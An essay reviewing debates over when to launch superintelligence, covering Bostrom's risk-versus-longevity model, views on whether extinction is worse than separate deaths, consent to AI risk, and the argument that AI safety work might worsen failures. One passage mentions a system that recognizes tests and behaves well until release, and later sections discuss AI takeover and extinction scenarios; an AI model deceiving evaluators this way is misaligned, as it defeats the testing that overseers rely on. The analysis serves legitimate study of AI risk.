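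Someone also has to be able to pause. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to take extra precautions, and Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that lead at a few months, so the 1.3-year pause he recommends would probably need an agreement between companies or governments.

### Other ways to live longer

The harm from waiting depends on how many people die in the meantime, and medicine could reduce that number without superintelligence. In the simplest model, if the hazard before launch fell to 1/1,400, m₀ and m₁ would be equal and p* would be zero. A successful launch would then add nothing to life expectancy, so people would have no reason to accept any risk.

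The fuller model includes discounting and better lives, so there is still something to gain. If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 50%, such a drop in mortality would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. With an initial risk of 95%, the pause would go from 5 years to 13.6, or to 29.4 at a discount rate of 1.5%. If mortality instead doubled, perhaps because AI had made war or engineered diseases more likely, the 5-year pause would shrink to 1.3 years.

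People can change their plans before anti-aging treatments arrive. Bostrom imagines that we become confident the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk would be minimal, since most people alive now would live to see it.

A commenter asked why Bostrom considers so many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely longevity treatments are. This is one of the better objections, because he effectively gives them no chance in his main results. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would favor a later launch, but said it had been slow so far. He thought AI might speed it up before superintelligence existed, which would be another reason to make any pause as late as possible. Others suggested freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine could revive them. He replied that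 current methods might already work but that hardly anyone uses them.

His answer doesn't settle the question, because even unlikely treatments can affect the decision. If there is a 20% chance that they will arrive in the next decade, launching now gives up that chance as well as the 40 years. That chance is b in the break-even formula, the probability of escaping without the gamble, which Bostrom sets to zero.

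### Testing before the launch

Unlike all of these versions, Bostrom's last model supposes that people don't know the risk. When AGI arrives, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Safety work then lowers the risk as before, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk at the time of a test has a 30% chance of failing it.

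By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is now a rule for when to launch given the results so far, instead of a date. Under this rule, systems that keep passing launch early and those that keep failing have to wait.

Tests don't always make the launch safer. In one scenario where AGI is available immediately, tests delay the launch from 3.9 years to 5.05 on average and lower the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where safety work goes faster in the middle years, tests bring the launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People benefit in both scenarios, in the second because they no longer have to hold back a system that is probably safe just in case it isn't.

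The gains are small, at most 3.6% in Bostrom's scenarios, partly because he assumes infrequent and insensitive tests. But he also assumes that a riskier system is always more likely to fail, which makes the tests look more useful than they might be. A system that could recognize a test and behave well until its release might pass every time. He also notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

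### Old and young

Nine years is too long to wait for a safer launch for someone who expects to live only another ten. The formula for p* gives each person a different answer if m₀ is their own hazard rather than the average. The table uses the original example, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year and no discounting.

| Expected years left without a launch | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
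|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | None |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 20 | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

A young woman and her grandfather could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still want launch dates more than 12 years apart. Using the average of 40 years produces a compromise that suits neither of them. Illness and poverty have the same effect as age, because people whose lives are short or hard have less to lose and more to gain.

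Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off, an approach called prioritarianism, would usually favor an earlier launch. The sick and the old need superintelligence soonest, and poor people have fewer years left on average than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations.

The result could reverse if a full life is about 70 years and anything beyond that adds little. The old would then have little to gain, while an early launch could deprive the young of decades of life. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that people undervalue late life because it now comes with pain and illness, which a successful launch would remove. He also cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study supports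 him, but it also shows how much time matters to people who have little of it, so even those who stand to gain most from a launch have something to lose.

Most people also care about their relatives. A grandfather might accept a later launch for his grandchildren's sake, and they might accept an earlier one for his. Bostrom guesses that these effects roughly cancel out.

The formula sets a level of risk at which to launch, and the risk will fall to that level as long as safety work continues. One commenter misread it as setting a number of years, and worried that people who always have about 40 years left would always wait three more and never launch. Bostrom thinks endless delay is a more realistic danger if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, because each new generation of leaders may find its own reasons for delay.

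### From the model to a policy

Nobody can simply set the launch date, and trying to change it may have side effects. Bostrom lists over a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. It might drive research into secret or military projects. If it came too early, people might be less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Computers would keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance more abruptly once it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Critics in the discussion answered that many of these problems describe failed pauses, and that a well-enforced pause would avoid them. Neither side gives probabilities for its claims, so we can't tell from the list whether a pause is worth attempting.

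Some people have read the paper as a recommendation despite Bostrom's disclaimer about policy. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Jan Kulveit, one of the first commenters, predicted that people would cite the calculation to suggest that acceleration is vaguely desirable, then retreat to its narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom replied that this was plausible, and that much of his other work had the same problem.

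In the copy on his website, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the forum copy, also labeled version 1.0, he writes that this is "plausible". "Plausible" is the right word because the claim depends on how much longer people would live, how fast the risk falls and who gets the treatment.

When asked about the person-affecting view, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that it was correct or that he endorsed it all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics and wanted to examine that part on its own. He had planned to repeat the analysis from an impersonal view but put it off because the paper was already too long, and he said he might never get to it.

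## Extinction compared with everyone dying separately

Bostrom argues for a launch on the grounds that everyone now alive will die without one. The writer Nicholas Decker goes further in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asking why the cause of death should matter much if we are all going to die anyway. He describes extinction as the "shuffling up" of deaths that were already going to happen. He thinks some safety work is worthwhile, but he would develop AGI at a substantial risk of extinction rather than stop AI entirely.

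His essay applies the nothing-to-lose argument to the whole species:

1. Everyone alive will die unless somebody builds AGI.
2. Extinction would kill the same people, so it changes only when and how they die.
3. Death is no loss to the dead, and people who never exist lose nothing either.

The second premise is right about the number of deaths, since each of us dies only once. At 170,000 deaths a day, it takes about 130 years for as many people to die as are alive today, and a catastrophe that killed everyone in an afternoon would cause the same number of deaths. If extinction is worse, it must be because of something other than the death toll.

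### The years people lose

Decker's view of death resembles that of Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us because we are not around to experience it. The philosopher Toby Handfield, in *A good exit*, gives the usual reply that death harms a person by depriving her of good things she would otherwise have had, whether or not she is there to notice. On this account, the people now alive would lose an average of 40 years each, or more than 300 billion years in total.

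Decker himself needs something like this account. If people lose nothing by dying, it is hard to see what they would gain by living for centuries. He could answer that what counts is people's wish to go on living, but they also wish to live the next 40 years, so losing those years would count too.

He also suggests that if death is bad in itself, it doesn't matter much when it happens. That would be true if every death carried the same fixed penalty, as catastrophe does for Chen's agent without discounting. But then a life of 1,400 years would be no improvement, because only literal immortality would avoid the penalty.

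A commenter on Decker's essay accuses him of being inconsistent about time. If only people alive now matter, then the far future counts for little, including any future in which AGI helps humanity settle the galaxy, but bringing everyone's death forward by decades matters a great deal.

The lost years therefore make immediate extinction worse than the deaths already coming, even if only the people now alive matter, so Decker has set the floor too high. But Bostrom's model already includes this loss and still allows a risk of up to 97%. A stronger case for caution has to rest on something his model leaves out.

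### Being survived by others

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them.

A commenter on Bostrom's paper imagined everyone in the world becoming infertile but living happily until they died. Nobody would die earlier, and no parent would bury a child because of it. The commenter was confident that almost any politician would still call it a catastrophe. If that reaction is right, extinction is bad for reasons beyond the years of life that living people would lose.

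| What extinction takes away | On a person-affecting view | On an impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining years of people alive now | Counts | Counts |
| The chance to be outlived by one's children | Counts for living parents | Counts |
| The continuation of shared projects | Counts for living people who care about them | Counts, but some generation will suffer this loss eventually |
| The lives of future people | Does not count in itself | Counts, if those lives would be good |

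The 40-year average already includes the years that children would lose, so those years should not count twice. The additional loss from extinction is to parents, who usually want their children to outlive them. When people die separately, most parents get this wish. Concern for children and concern for parents are not equivalent in this comparison, because losing a parent is part of an ordinary life and losing all of one's descendants at once is not. Bostrom's guess that the two concerns roughly cancel out may still be right about the best launch date.

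One disadvantage of separate deaths is that they leave mourners. A sudden extinction leaves none, so someone who cares only about experiences would have to count this in its favor. One of Decker's readers admitted having no argument against this view, but found it hard to imagine a parent accepting her own death and her child's because nobody would be left to grieve.

A person-affecting view limits whose interests count, but not what those people may care about. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom on this point, because Bostrom mostly counts people's well-being and not their other preferences. Häggström is alive now and cares about future generations, but Bostrom's analysis leaves that preference out.

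### Projects that need a next generation

Some of the things people care about most, such as a science, a language or a political cause, can succeed only if others carry them on. One source of this idea is Lenman's *On becoming extinct* (2002). As Handfield reports it, Lenman compares our dismay at imminent extinction to that of a couple who planned to have children and discover that they can't. Samuel Scheffler makes the stronger claim that many ordinary activities would lose their value for us if nobody came after us. Handfield considers this the most powerful reason to prolong the species.

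*Unfinished Business* develops Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business undone. This loss differs from the loss of future happiness, since even a short future might be long enough to finish the business. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that letting humanity end would also wrong earlier people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, even if everyone alive agreed to it. A person-affecting view can include that wrong only if people who used to exist still count.

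The stars will eventually go out, so some generation will be the last. Lenman concludes that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no obvious difference when this happens. This applies the nothing-to-lose argument to human extinction. Handfield replies that postponing extinction benefits the people who would otherwise have been last, because their projects continue, and doesn't make the new last generation worse off, since those people would not otherwise have existed. These person-affecting reasons therefore always favor delay, at least if the later generations have lives worth living.

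Extinction can also look harmless if we compare it with a bleak enough alternative. Mogensen discusses an example from Jeff McMahan in which a young person steps in front of a bus and dies. If she had survived the crash, she would have died of her injuries a few weeks later. It would be absurd to conclude that she lost only a few weeks of life. McMahan instead compares her death with the life she would have had without the crash, and Mogensen thinks we should judge extinction in a similar way. When deciding what to do, however, we still have to count any other disaster that is really coming.

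### How much the successors change the answer

Let F be the value that a living person places on humanity continuing after her death, measured in years of her own life. Assume for simplicity that humanity continues if nobody launches superintelligence, and also if a launch succeeds. Only a failed launch then takes F away. With Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years and a risk of failure x, launching now is better for her than never launching when

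(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F, so x < 1,360/(1,400 + F)

If success brings only 60 years, the limit is 20/(60 + F).

| Value of humanity continuing (F) | Highest tolerable risk if success brings 1,400 years | Highest tolerable risk if success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 40 years | 94.4% | 20% |
| 400 years | 75.6% | 4.3% |
| 1,400 years | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| 14,000 years | 8.8% | 0.1% |

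Someone who would die today to save humanity, giving up her remaining 40 years, values its survival at 40 years or more. If she values it at exactly 40, even this much concern hardly changes the limit when the prize is 1,400 years, but it has a much larger effect when the prize is 60. The person-affecting case for caution therefore depends on how much people care about their successors and on whether they value a very long life at its full length.

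Decker believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking to live to 1,000. He expects the person to dismiss the idea as crazy rather than accept even a 1% chance. Neither offers survey evidence, and Decker's "some risk" could mean one in a million.

A commenter who doubted that people care strongly about the distant future cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked the question in its plainest form. The commenter also pointed to falling birth rates. This is some evidence against a very large F. But ranking catastrophes is different from agreeing to risk one, and people can want humanity to continue without wanting more children themselves.

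### Lives that never begin

On an impersonal view, most of the loss from extinction may be the people who are never born. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war ends human history.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) shows how much counting future generations can change the expected loss. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If we also count the 10^16 people who might live on Earth in the future, one of Bostrom's more conservative estimates, the expected loss is ten billion lives. Häggström now regards future generations as an impractical detour in arguments about AI, since the danger to people alive today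 is reason enough to act.

Decker replies that people who care about the number of future lives should want AGI, because it would help humanity spread across the galaxy. This would be a good argument if the only alternative to launching AGI now were never leaving Earth, but humanity might also spread later by a safer route. The break-even formula includes that possibility as b, the chance of escape without the gamble.

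For people alive today, Bostrom sets b to zero, because without a launch they will all die. On an impersonal view, escape means that humanity reaches its long future, regardless of who is alive then. If that future is vast, the remaining years of people alive now hardly matter, and the break-even chance of success is almost exactly b. If humanity would have a 90% chance of reaching that future by waiting, an immediate launch needs a 90% chance of success, so the tolerable risk of failure is 10%.

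One of Decker's readers made a similar calculation. Launching soon gives a 30% chance of a future lasting ten billion years plus a few hundred, while caution gives a 90% chance of ten billion years. The extra centuries are worth almost nothing compared with the lost probability. The reader acknowledged that the result would change if humanity were more likely to die of something AGI could have prevented. The impersonal view can therefore justify a desperate gamble only if humanity itself has poor prospects without it, not merely because every individual will die.

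Decker also questions whether we can speak of future people's interests at all. If their parents had conceived a moment later, different people would have existed, so almost any decision changes who will live. But replacing one set of people with another may leave the world about as good as before, while extinction replaces them with nobody. Finally, Decker argues that the far future is unknowable because he can match every terrible vision of it with an equally good one, but if that's true, he can't rely on the galaxy either.

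### Views in between

Many people think it would be wrong to create a miserable person but don't think that a person's being happy would be a reason to create her. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Critics have argued that it makes extinction desirable, since a few future lives will be miserable and the happy ones count for nothing. Mogensen shows that this doesn't follow, because a happy life that is neutral in itself can still cancel out something bad.

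Unfortunately for defenders of survival, it can cancel out something good as well. Mogensen gives an example with three possible worlds:

- In world A, one woman exists and her life is worth 5.
- In world B, her life is worth 6, and a second person has a life worth 1.
- In world C, both people exist and each life is worth 5.

World C is better than B because it is more equal and has a higher total wellbeing. But C differs from A only by an additional happy life, so if adding such a life is neutral, C is not better than A. So B can't be better than A either, even though the woman is better off in B and the second person's life is worth living.

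The same could happen to the benefit living people get from having successors. Their projects would continue, but adding the neutral lives needed to continue them could make the outcome no better overall. Leaving possible people out of the calculation, as the formula with F does, avoids this result.

Other philosophers value humanity for its own sake, as one might want to preserve a great painting even if a better one could replace it. Mogensen doubts that this supports survival as strongly as its defenders think, partly because humans are destroying species and ecosystems that are also worth preserving. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* also argues against adding a separate value for humanity to the welfare of future lives. Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, points to a problem with relying on welfare alone. A dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia,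 but losing the dystopia seems much less terrible than losing the utopia.

Not every impersonal view counts extinction as a loss. If future lives, including those of animals, would be bad on balance, extinction could be an improvement. Handfield expects that impartial reasons will eventually favor ending the species, while the last generations will still have strong personal reasons to continue it. So counting future lives makes extinction worse than everyone dying separately only if we expect the future to be good.

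### Studying one view at a time

Häggström objects to Bostrom publishing the calculation for living people first and postponing the one that includes future generations. If superintelligence destroys everything in the meantime, the second calculation will never appear. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for such a choice even if they say they aren't recommending a policy.

In the forum discussion, Bostrom defended studying one view at a time. Several of his earlier papers focused mostly on the impersonal view, which he thinks is even further from how governments make decisions, since they spend much more on their current citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

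Bostrom's method is legitimate, and his title makes clear that he is writing about existing people. But someone who is unsure whether only existing people count can't act on his analysis alone, because the other view might reverse the answer. With the numbers above, the tolerable risk is 97% if only existing people count and 10% otherwise.

Another critic imagined earlier generations following the same reasoning. Suppose people in the Middle Ages had found an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all. By Bostrom's simplest formula they should have taken it, and we would probably not be here. A strictly person-affecting view doesn't count this as an objection, because people who never exist lose nothing. Anyone who would be glad that they refused must therefore care about more than the people alive at the time.

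### Who may take the risk

Even if everyone had something to gain from the gamble, that wouldn't entitle a company to take it on their behalf. Häggström's 2025 paper begins with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and the two family members with him. The driver asks for permission. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström believed were at risk.

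Decker thinks it would be hypocritical to object on these grounds, because we all endanger others without their consent when we drive to work or pass on the flu. Häggström agrees that nobody can avoid every risk. He would not object to a chance of disaster as small as one in 10^30, and he notes that even crossing a street could set off events that end in catastrophe. Decker thinks that if we argue about which numbers are acceptable, we concede that only consequences matter. This is a mistake, since a speed limit is also a number, and a driver may not break it just because he expects the benefits to outweigh the danger to everyone else.

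The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that people state their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. His own is 2%. Häggström doesn't give a figure, but says his limit is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit separately to every new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

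A patient can refuse a treatment, but consent is harder to define for eight billion people. If everyone could veto a technology, nobody could ever introduce one, but without a veto some people bear the risk against their will. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also cites polls suggesting that most people, at least in the West, would like to slow AI development.

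Bostrom says his surgery comparison leaves the final decision to the patient. He sees his calculations as information about people's interests, which can be useful whoever ought to decide. This answers the charge that he ignores the patient's wishes, but it doesn't give a company permission to launch. Häggström requires consent before a launch, and that requirement would still apply if extinction were no worse than separate deaths. A unanimous vote to launch would remove his objection, but a failure would be just as bad.

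Some of Bostrom's commenters argue that waiting also affects people without their consent. One wrote that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying cures. Another replied that failing to help people is different from harming them. In this commenter's examples, a factory that releases a carcinogen harms its victims, but a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure does not harm anyone. The first commenter answered that a government ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head.

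This distinction makes no difference in an expected-value calculation. A year lost to cancer counts the same as a year lost to a failed launch, and Bostrom's model includes both. The distinction matters for consent, because if a ban harms people, its supporters need permission too. A majority vote could settle the matter either way, but it would bind people with opposite interests, since the old do best with an early launch and the young do best with a later one. Many of the old would die before a delayed launch, while launching when the risk is still 50% would expose the young to that risk too.

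## AI safety work if failure is inevitable

In *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) set out an argument that inevitable catastrophe is a reason to avoid safety work, rather than a reason to gamble, as in the nothing-to-lose argument. If AI is bound to fail eventually, they argue, measures that keep it from failing now give it time to become more powerful, so it will do more damage when it does fail. They present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion.

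Their example is a rock climber who is four feet off the ground and asks us for chalk. We are certain that she will fall, and the chalk would only help her climb higher first. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk. The gambler in Ross's model was also certain to lose everything, but her ruin was equally bad whenever it came, while the climber's fall becomes more dangerous the higher she goes.

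### The argument about AI

In the simplest version of the argument, we are certain of three things:

1. AI will suffer a safety failure.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.

If all three are true, safety measures are sure to make things worse, so they have a lower expected value than doing nothing.

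Few people would be certain that a later failure is always worse. A more powerful AI might help us build better defenses, for example. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this by imagining spikes and pillows below the climber. Suppose a fall does 1 unit of harm per foot if she lands on pillows and 3 if she lands on spikes, and each is equally likely. Falling 20 feet onto pillows does 20 units of harm, less than the 30 from falling 10 feet onto spikes. But on average a 20-foot fall does 40 units of harm and a 10-foot fall does 20, so we still shouldn't give her the chalk.

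The weaker version of the argument therefore uses expectations. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect things to go, and we expect it to be more powerful if we do safety work. The argument also relies on a "common decency" premise, that we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse. This version still assumes that AI will fail. It allows uncertainty only about how much harm the failure will do and how much safety work will affect that harm.

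In this argument, a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument applies only to safety measures that let the danger grow. It doesn't apply, for example, to sterilizing a scalpel, which doesn't make the scalpel more dangerous, or to locking a door, which doesn't make burglars more powerful.

### A ceiling on harm

Suppose the harm from a failure grows by 10 a year until it reaches a maximum of 100, and each year before the failure is worth 4. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Cappelen and colleagues.

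| Year of failure | Value of the years before it | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | −50 | −30 |
| 10 | 40 | −100 | −60 |
| 15 | 60 | −100 | −40 |
| 25 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 40 | 160 | −100 | +60 |

For the first ten years, each year of delay adds 4 in value and 10 in harm, so delay makes things worse. After that, each year adds 4 in value and no further harm. Failing at year 25 is as good as failing immediately, and failing at year 40 is much better.

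Whether safety work helps therefore depends on how long it delays the failure, and a little can be worse than none even when a lot would help. If AI would otherwise fail at year 5, a delay until year 10 doubles the loss from 30 to 60. A delay until year 17.5 brings the loss back to 30, and a longer delay reduces it below 30.

The reversal depends on both the ceiling and the value of the years. Without a ceiling, failing at year 40 would be worth 160 − 400 = −240. With a ceiling but no value in the years, all failures after year 10 would be equally bad. If each year were worth 12, delay would always improve the outcome, with or without a ceiling.

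The advice about the climber reverses in the same way once she is high enough for any fall to kill her, because refusing her the chalk then only makes her die sooner.

Cappelen and colleagues write in a footnote that if there is a maximum level of damage, the argument applies until the climber reaches a height that might be fatal. But they doubt that the damage from AI has such a maximum, because AI could do worse than kill everyone by enslaving people and torturing them forever.

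Cappelen and Hawthorne later gave a reason to think that lasting misery is less likely than extinction. They wrote a companion paper with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, *AI Survival Stories* (2025), about how humanity might survive AI. Kate Vredenburgh, a critic of the paper, suggested that people might survive but live badly for a very long time. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) replied that an AI competing with us for resources would have little reason to stop once it had reduced people to subsistence. Whatever led it to go that far would also lead it to reduce them below subsistence, and they would die out. Lasting misery would seem to require an AI with the goal of making people miserable.

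Delay can be worthwhile even if we aren't sure that harm has a ceiling. Suppose there is some chance that harm keeps growing by 10 a year after year 10. Delay after that point is still an improvement if the chance is below 40%, because the expected growth in harm is then less than the 4 that each extra year is worth. But the harm from an outcome like eternal torture could grow much faster, and even a small chance of that might outweigh the value of the extra years.

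The ceiling also makes it hard to define failure. If a failure means 10,000 deaths, a later one could be far worse, since the world's population is about 800,000 times that number. It is also fairly easy to believe that such a failure will happen at some point, but AI would still exist afterward and could fail again. Extinction would be final, but it can hardly get worse with delay, and it is much harder to be certain that it will happen. No single definition makes every part of the argument convincing, though Cappelen and colleagues say that it works for various definitions and that the choice is "delicate".

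### Optimism

To deny that AI is bound to fail, an optimist has to believe that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Preventing many accidents isn't enough, because fewer accidents mean a longer wait for the next one, and on this argument a longer wait makes the next one worse.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons, which they call bottlenecking, the perfection barrier and equilibrium fluctuation. Bottlenecking means that every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a switch that cuts the power, and there is a limit to how reliable these can be.

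The perfection barrier is that making a powerful system safe takes precision, while a powerful system that acts at random will do plenty of damage. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the middle tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again.

The paper argues that using AI to keep AI safe would not prevent disaster indefinitely. Even if AI's power to protect us grew as fast as its power to harm us, the balance between them would fluctuate. The paper compares this to Superman and Lex Luthor both getting stronger. Superman may usually be ahead, but Luthor will be ahead at some point, and the later that happens, the greater the disaster.

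These are reasonable grounds for expecting a failure eventually, but they give little indication of when it will happen, which matters a great deal if the time before it has value. They also depend on potential harm having no ceiling. The authors say that safety would have to become "arbitrarily close to perfect" if potential harm grew without limit. But if harm can't exceed 100, a 1% chance of failure keeps the expected harm to 1 at most, however powerful AI becomes.

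In a footnote, they consider someone who thinks safety work will almost certainly fail but supports it anyway, because a small chance of an AI utopia is worth the risk. This is the same nothing-to-lose argument, used to defend safety work. They aren't convinced, because they expect the potential damage to outgrow the benefit of success.

The illustration shows how large the chance of success would have to be. Suppose that AI would fail at year 5 without safety work, for a total of −30. With safety work, it either fails at year 10, for −60, or never fails, which is worth S. If the chance that it never fails is s, safety work is better when

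s × S − 60 × (1 − s) > −30, so s > 30/(S + 60)

For safety work to be worthwhile, the chance of never failing must be above 11.5% if never failing is worth 50 or 200 good years, and above 2.8% if it is worth 250 or 1,000. So the argument against safety work can fail to hold if we are only 97% sure that AI will fail, even though delay makes failure worse. The weaker version of the argument is not nearly as weak as it seems, because it keeps the most important assumption.

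Several replies to the companion paper bear on that assumption. Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that the paper fails to show that extremely powerful AI systems will come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne report his view that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction, since countries often have them without destroying one another. They respond that countries deter one another because they are comparably powerful, and that we may have no way to deter a superintelligence. But they also say that none of their arguments proves that alignment, the effort to give AI goals compatible with ours, will fail.

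Another critic, Leonard Dung, suggested that they had overestimated the risk by leaving out some ways to survive, such as well-behaved AIs keeping the others in check. They accepted this in principle but doubted that it would change the estimate much. So two of the climbing paper's three authors don't regard the destruction of humanity as certain. This is consistent with the paper, since AI could kill 10,000 people without destroying humanity.

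### Mitigation

Instead of trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, we could try to limit how far the damage spreads. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such measures can be useful, and have no objection to developing an antiviral if an AI is about to infect somebody with a virus. But they don't expect mitigation to do much about an AI Armageddon, because it faces the same bottlenecks as prevention, and repairing damage takes even more precision than avoiding it. It is easy to make a ripple in a pond by throwing a rock but very hard to undo it, and deaths cannot be undone at all.

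They also argue that mitigation could backfire, because if it delays the failure as well as softening it, AI will be more powerful when it fails. This is possible, but it depends on how much the measure softens the failure. Suppose a measure halves the harm in the illustration, so that the harm grows by 5 a year up to 50. The worst possible total is then −10, for a failure at year 10. If AI would otherwise have failed at year 5, for a total of −30, the measure is worth having no matter how long it delays the failure.

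Mitigation could also make the date of failure less predictable without changing the average. If harm accelerates over time, this increases expected harm, because late failures add more damage than early ones avoid. Suppose harm is the square of the number of years before failure. A failure at year 10 does 100 units of harm, while an even chance of failure at year 5 or year 15 does an average of (25 + 225)/2 = 125. A ceiling on harm can reverse this result. In the illustration, where harm cannot exceed 100 units, a failure at year 10 still does 100 units, but an even chance of year 5 or year 15 does an average of only (50 + 100)/2 = 75.

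Some measures both prevent failures and soften them. The authors give the example of handles fixed to the rock, which make the climb easier and also give the climber something to grab as she falls. They concede that the handles could be a great idea even if she ends up falling from higher up. This concession matters because much AI safety work may be more like handles than chalk. They say adversarial training, which exposes a system to attacks so that it learns to resist them, has elements of both preventing and softening failures. They add that it is often unclear which category a piece of safety research belongs to, and they leave most of that sorting for later work.

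### The years before a failure

Cappelen and colleagues address what happens before the failure in their discussion of "holism", their name for several views on which we should consider all the consequences of safety work, not just the first disaster. On one version, the benefits of AI, such as cures for terrible illnesses, could outweigh even an Armageddon at the end.

They reply that this is highly speculative and that every possible benefit has a competing harm. An AI that could cure cancer, for example, could also create a horrific virus. They add that they have no strong views on the matter. Yet they accept the same kind of reasoning about airplanes. Maintenance checklists may have helped make larger planes possible, and larger planes have worse crashes, but they think the benefits of mass transportation clearly outweigh the crashes. Planes have a long record and future AI doesn't, which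 is a good reason to be less confident about AI but not to set its benefits to zero.

Delay also has value that doesn't depend on what AI does for us. If a failure would kill everyone, each year before it is another year of ordinary life for billions of people, which is W in the break-even formula.

Delaying the failure is worth much less if it would kill 10,000 people, because almost everyone else would go on living either way. The illustration leaves this out because it gives every year the same value and assumes that any failure ends the good years. Extra time is worth most when the failure would be total, which is also when its harm can grow least. The argument against safety work is therefore strongest for accidents well short of extinction.

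According to another version of holism, even if a disaster is coming, we should at least prevent the smaller ones on the way. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. If we do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Obviously we should save the village, so we shouldn't judge an action by the size of the first disaster alone.

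They answer that the future of AI is less certain than this. A superintelligence might ignore us, as we ignore ants. An early disaster might also make later ones less likely, as when the destruction of the village leads the town to improve its security. In the example, even a small effect of this kind could outweigh the loss of the village's 2,000 people. If losing the village raised the chance of saving both the town and the city by half a percentage point, it would save 2,150 lives on average. This calculation supports their answer, but only if people respond to the disaster.

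They also point out that safety work could bring the final disaster forward, because AI that seems safe attracts more funding and so becomes dangerous sooner. But this is a drawback only if the time before the disaster has value. If it does, the extra time counts in favor of safety work that postpones the disaster.

The two claims are compatible because the argument concerns how powerful AI is when it fails, which can change even if the date of failure doesn't. Safety work that speeds up AI development might leave the failure at year 5 but give AI the power it would otherwise have had at year 10. In the illustration, the total would drop from −30 to 20 − 100 = −80. As some evidence for this worry, Sterri and Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that techniques for aligning AI, such as training it on human feedback, have arguably been crucial to its commercial success.

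A pause has the opposite effect, because it adds years without adding power. If AI can't fail while development is on hold, a five-year pause before the failure at year 5 adds 20 in benefit and no harm, which raises the total from −30 to −10. In a forum discussion of *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, one commenter objected that pausing is the main safety measure people argue for, and that the climber is a poor comparison for it. This is correct, but it limits the argument more than it refutes it. Another commenter, who works on alignment methods, thought the paper's criticism did apply to those methods. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their argument might lead to a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware, which fits the comparison, since a climber who is bound to fall should come down or at least stop climbing.

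### What we could learn

If the climber falls a few feet and is barely hurt, she may carry on as before, but if she breaks an ankle, she may change her methods. Similarly, safety work could be useful by making the first AI failure serious enough to learn from.

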